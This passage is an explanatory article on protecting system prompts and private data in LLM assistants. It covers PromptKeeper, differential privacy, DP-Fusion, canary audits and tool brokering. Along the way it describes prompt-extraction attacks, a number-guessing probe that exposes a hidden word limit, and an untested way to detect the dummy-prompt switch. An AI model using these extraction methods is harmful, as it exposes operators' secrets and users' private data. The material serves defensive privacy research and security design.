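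At temperature zero, an attacker learns nothing more by repeating a question, and if 47 is the model's top choice for every PIN, that answer reveals nothing about the PIN. But the attacker can ask other questions, and for each one, two answers may be so close in probability that the PIN determines which one the model gives.

A company could keep random numbers from leaking the secret by having the assistant call an ordinary random-number program. If the program never reads the context and the assistant passes on its output unchanged, the numbers are independent of the secret.

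Limiting how many answers a customer can collect also helps, although an attacker can pool answers from several accounts. Replacing the secret regularly is more effective, because answers collected under the old secret contain no information about the new one.

### Replacing suspicious answers

A company can also check each answer for signs of the system prompt and replace the ones that reveal too much. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, do this with a statistical test instead of a judge that reads for meaning:

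1. Before launch, the company collects answers that the model wrote with its system prompt and others that it wrote without one.
2. It computes the average log-probability per token of each answer. This produces two ranges of scores, one typical of answers that depend on the prompt and one typical of answers that don't.
3. When the assistant answers a customer, software checks which range the new score fits better.
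4. If the answer appears to depend on the prompt, the model writes a new one under a *dummy prompt*. This has the same length and language as the real prompt but contains only general instructions for a chatbot.

The company chooses how strict the test is. At the usual setting, only about 5 per cent of the answers that depend on the prompt should pass.

Jiang and colleagues used this method to protect 79 real system prompts on two small open models. The table shows how closely the attackers' reconstructions, or the answers they obtained, matched the original prompts, using token F1, a measure of shared words. The ordinary questions ask the assistant to describe itself, as in the attack by Zhang and colleagues.

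| Model and attack | No defence | PromptKeeper | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, requests to reveal the prompt | 56.3 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary questions | 33.6 | 24.5 | 22.0 |
| Mistral 7B, requests to reveal the prompt | 59.2 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary questions | 37.2 | 27.8 | 21.5 |

The last column is the score an attacker gets when there is no prompt to leak. Relative to that baseline, PromptKeeper almost eliminates the leak from requests to reveal the prompt. With ordinary questions, about a fifth of the leak remains on Llama and two-fifths on Mistral. A filter that rewrote suspicious requests barely helped against ordinary questions, lowering the attacker's score on Llama only to 31.9.

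The method can also replace too many good answers, because useful answers often depend on the system prompt the assistant is supposed to follow. If customers' questions resemble those the company used to set up the test, the usual setting would replace about 95 per cent of the answers written under the real prompt.

Jiang and colleagues report that their assistants still followed their prompts well, but Yang and colleagues found a large loss of usefulness. On a ten-point scale, they rated the usefulness of answers between 4.0 and 5.6 under PromptKeeper, compared with 6.0 to 7.6 under four defences based on instructions. They attribute the loss to false alarms, which occur because answers to open-ended questions vary more than the test assumes.

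They also tested two defences that replace the readable prompt with learned numerical values. These almost completely stopped attackers from extracting the prompt's text, but usefulness was again low, between 4.0 and 5.3. A learned prompt that works still shapes the answers, so a competitor could infer much of what it does from them.

### Can an outsider detect the switch?

PromptKeeper replaces an answer that leaks the hidden prompt with a new one written using a dummy prompt, because a refusal would reveal that the original was sensitive. Jiang and colleagues demonstrate this with an email assistant whose hidden prompt limits drafts to 100 words. An attacker tells it to say "I draft at most 20 words", then tries other numbers up to 200. If the defence simply blocks leaking answers, the assistant gives no answer only when the number is near 100, which reveals the limit. With the dummy prompt,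 the assistant repeats the sentence every time.

That example shows that switching prompts is safer than refusing, but not that the switch is undetectable. The researchers designed the dummy prompt to make replaced answers look normal, but they didn't test whether someone could tell them apart from the rest. It might be possible, because Prompt Detective can detect differences as small as typing errors in a system prompt when it has enough answers to compare.

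An attacker might combine a guess with a task that depends on the real prompt. For example, a customer could ask the email assistant to state a word limit and then draft a long message. If the draft exceeds its usual length only when the stated limit is 100, the customer learns that the guess triggered the dummy prompt. Nobody appears to have tried this. The company could prevent it by using the dummy prompt for every answer, but then the real prompt would have no effect.

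PromptKeeper also checks one answer at a time, and it isn't designed to detect a PIN that becomes clear only when someone compares twenty lists. It needs token probabilities, which a company often lacks if it rents a model instead of running its own.

### A privacy budget for generated text

Differential privacy limits the leak itself, whatever method the attacker uses to read the answers. Take two versions of the private data, D and D′, that differ in one record. A system satisfies differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

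P(output in S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S | D′) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The *privacy budget* ε controls how much one record can change the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If both are zero, the output is independent of the record.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether one person's record is in the data, and both answers are equally likely at the start. With δ at zero, the attacker's accuracy can't exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε):

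| Privacy budget ε | Largest change in probability | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88.1% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

A budget of 10 guarantees almost no protection for the answer to a single yes-or-no question, although a real attack may be much less successful than the limit allows.

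To generate text within a budget, software can combine the model's outputs from many separate prompts. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the general method:

1. The software divides the private records among many prompts, each asking for the same kind of text.
2. The model computes the probabilities for the next token separately under each prompt.
3. The software combines them in a way that limits the effect of any one record, and picks a token.
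4. It adds that token to every prompt and repeats the process.

Each record appears in only one prompt, so it affects only one vote on each token. The strength of that vote also has to be limited. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) does this by *clipping*, which moves any score outside a set range to the nearest edge of the range. The method then adds up the clipped scores and samples from the result. The randomness of ordinary sampling provides the privacy, so the method needs no extra noise.

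### A worked example: a thousand patients

Suppose a clinic wants a model to summarise what its patients have in common, using 1,000 records, each in its own prompt. The software clips every token's score to between −10 and 10, averages each token's scores across the prompts, and samples at temperature 1.

Removing one patient's record changes any token's average score by at most 10/1,000, or 0.01. In the worst case, the record raises one token's score by 0.01 and lowers all the others by the same amount, which changes that token's probability by a factor of at most e^0.02, or about 1.02. Each token therefore uses 0.02 of the privacy budget.

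These privacy losses add up, because the attacker sees every token. A 100-token summary has a total loss of 2, which limits the attacker's accuracy to 88 per cent. To keep it below about 73 per cent, the clinic would have to stop after 50 tokens. If it published ten different 100-token summaries, the total would be 20, and the guarantee would be practically worthless. More careful accounting can give a lower total, but the total still grows with the length of the text. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that each published token also becomes part of the context for the next, so an accurate total has to cover the whole interaction.

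This protection depends on how many records the clinic has. With 100 records instead of 1,000, the privacy loss per token would be ten times as high, and with only one record it would be 20. The method works by hiding one patient among many, so it can't protect the only PIN in a system prompt.

### Protecting a single secret

A method for a single secret can compare the model's probabilities with and without it. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, have software mark the sensitive words in a document and run the model on two versions, one with those words and one with blanks in their place. At each token, the software blends the two sets of probabilities:

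blended probability = λ × (probability with the secret) + (1 − λ) × (probability without it)

The software picks the largest λ, between 0 and 1, that keeps the blend within a set distance of the version without the secret. In the earlier example of a private person's address, the passage raised the probability of the token "14" a hundredfold, from 0.006 to 0.60. With λ at 0.01, the blended probability is about 0.012, twice the probability without the passage.

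If a document contains several kinds of sensitive detail, such as names and dates, the user can set a separate limit for each. The model then runs once for each kind and once more for the version with blanks. These runs can happen at the same time, so the reader waits little longer, but the company pays for all of them. Thareja and colleagues report a perplexity six times lower than that of related methods.

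The guarantee covers only the words the software marks. If the software misses a name, or leaves a pronoun that reveals someone's gender, that information is unprotected. The number of blanks also matches the length of the hidden words, which could narrow down a name.

The researchers cite a standard formula for converting their limit into a privacy budget. With their settings, the formula adds 6.9 to the budget, however small λ is. A budget of 6.9 alone would allow an attacker 99.9 per cent accuracy on a yes-or-no question. This is partly a flaw of the formula, since the marked words don't affect the answer at all when λ = 0. But it means the budget is a poor measure of the real risk, so tests of actual attacks matter more.

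When the secret is a PIN unrelated to the task, setting λ to zero gives the best privacy without reducing quality. This amounts to removing the PIN from the prompt.

### Newer methods and their costs

Recent research aims to produce better text from the same budget:

- *InvisibleInk* (2025) reports that an earlier method needed at least a hundred times the computing power of ordinary generation to produce acceptable text. Its own method reduces the cost and is meant for long answers.
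- Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, group similar records before combining them. Prompts about the same subject tend to agree on the next token, whereas a mixture of subjects produces worse text. They also use medians instead of averages, because one unusual record moves a median less when the others agree. The strength of this guarantee depends on the data.
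- *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* adjusts the noise according to how much the separate predictions disagree. It uses a different measure of privacy.
- *DP-MIND* (2026) is about very long contexts. It finds that existing methods don't adequately handle a million tokens.

A company that answers many questions from the same records can also use its privacy budget once, to create an artificial version of those records. The assistant then reads only the artificial documents, so its answers use no more of the budget, however many an attacker collects. But an artificial set of patient records can preserve common patterns and shouldn't preserve the details of one patient, so a doctor can't use it to look up that patient's dosage.

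### What audits of private methods found

A mathematical guarantee can be too loose to be informative, and it can be implemented wrongly. Choi and colleagues therefore tested private methods by attacking them. In each trial, they tossed a coin to decide whether to put a *canary*, a unique string such as a random code, among the examples in the prompt. They then sent a request designed to reveal the canary and guessed from the answer whether the prompt contained it.

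If the attacker is right in a share a of the trials, the corresponding budget is

ε = log(a / (1 − a))

For example, 73 correct guesses in 100 trials give an estimated budget of about 1. With so few trials, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 64 and 82 per cent, which corresponds to a budget of 0.6 to 1.5. An estimate clearly above the budget a method promised would mean that the method or its software is faulty. An estimate below that budget is weaker evidence that the method works, because a better attack might guess correctly more often.

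Choi and colleagues tested two methods. One sorts texts into categories by counting the answers from separate prompts as votes and adding noise to the counts. The other produces longer answers by combining sentence embeddings. Their attacks on both methods became more accurate as the promised budget increased from 0 to 10, so the budget controlled the leak even against requests written to expose it.

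The methods were less useful than ordinary prompts. In the sorting tasks, private examples at a budget of 1 gave much better results than no examples, but larger budgets added little. For summaries and questions about documents, quality rose with the budget but stayed well below the model's quality when software didn't combine its answers. Choi and colleagues conclude that existing methods often either leak private information or perform badly.

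The audits covered single requests, not long conversations. The attacks worked poorly on smaller models, probably because those models couldn't follow the instructions in the request, so a low score doesn't show that a small model is safe.

### Keeping the password out of the context

A password has to reach the system that checks it, but the model never needs to see it. Consider again the shoe shop whose assistant needs the key QX7T41 to open the refund database. The developer can store the key in a separate program and give the model only a name for the tool, such as "refund database":

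1. A customer asks for a refund, and the model sends the program the order number and the amount.
2. The program checks that the customer owns the order and that the amount is within the limit.
3. It adds the key and sends the request to the database.
4. It removes any trace of the key from the reply and tells the model whether the refund went through.

If the key QX7T41 is kept out of the model's context, replacing it with another working key doesn't change that context. The output distribution is therefore the same for every key, so an attacker can't learn anything about the key from the answers, even by collecting a million of them or running the same model.

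This protection depends on the software around the model. An error message that repeats the key would put it back in the context, and so would a tool that lets the agent read the program's settings file. The name the model uses must not depend on the secret, either. If the name is a scrambled version of a four-digit PIN, for instance, an attacker who knows the scrambling method can try all 10,000 PINs to find the one that matches.

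Even if a separate program holds the key, an attacker who can't learn QX7T41 might still persuade the assistant to request a refund, so the program has to check each request itself. NHIMG, which publishes a journal on machine and AI identities, suggests brokered access of this kind, or a token with limited permissions. Such a token can leak like any other secret if the model sees it, but a thief can do less with it, especially if it expires soon.

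Developers don't always keep secrets out of the system prompt. Yang and colleagues found access secrets, such as keys and private server addresses, in 1.6 per cent of the system prompts they extracted. One popular travel-planning application had the key for its map service in its prompt.

In August 2026, OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software developers, released a new list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models (OWASP, 2026). One of them is *hidden context exposure*, which covers system prompts, developers' instructions and tool descriptions. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, developers should assume that outsiders can discover this material, and shouldn't store credentials in it or rely on it alone to decide who may do what.

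SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* mainly recommends moving sensitive data to systems that the model can't access directly. It also recommends limiting how often someone can query the assistant. The vulnerability category it describes replaces an earlier one limited to system prompts, and includes context that an attacker infers or reconstructs. Statistical leakage therefore fits the definition, although SecureFlag's examples involve direct extraction.

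### Facts the model has to use

A separate program can use a password because the task doesn't depend on what the password is. But if someone with diabetes asks for a week of dinners, a model needs to know the diagnosis to plan a good menu, and without it may suggest something harmful. Anyone who reads the menu may then infer the condition. As Jiang and colleagues note about system prompts, perfect privacy would require withholding the information from the model, which would also make it useless.

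An assistant can still load the diagnosis only for tasks that need it, such as planning a menu, and leave it out when it writes to the landlord. The email then can't leak the diagnosis, provided nothing else in the context depends on it. This is safer than loading the whole memory file and telling the model to be discreet.

In *information-flow control*, software enforces labels that state who may see each piece of data, and anything computed from the data inherits its label. These rules are strict for a language model, because every token it writes can depend on everything in its context. If the context contains a diagnosis, the software has to treat the entire answer as medical information, even if the answer is a list of random numbers.

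Asking the user to approve each message before the model sends it wouldn't solve the problem, because a person can spot a diagnosis in an email but not a slight shift in the choice of words or numbers.

A better arrangement uses two models. One reads the private data and can return only a choice from a short list, and the other writes the message without seeing the data. Suppose a patient's assistant has to arrange a meeting around hospital visits. The first model reads the calendar and picks one of four possible times. The second receives only that time and writes the invitation. The invitation can reveal at most two bits about the calendar, however long it is, because the choice among four times is the only information from the calendar that the second model receives.

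The limit applies to each choice, so many meetings could still reveal a pattern, such as a patient who is never free on Thursday mornings. The arrangement also works only for tasks with a simple result. A letter to a specialist about the patient's symptoms can't be reduced to one of four options, and the model that writes it must have the symptoms in its context.
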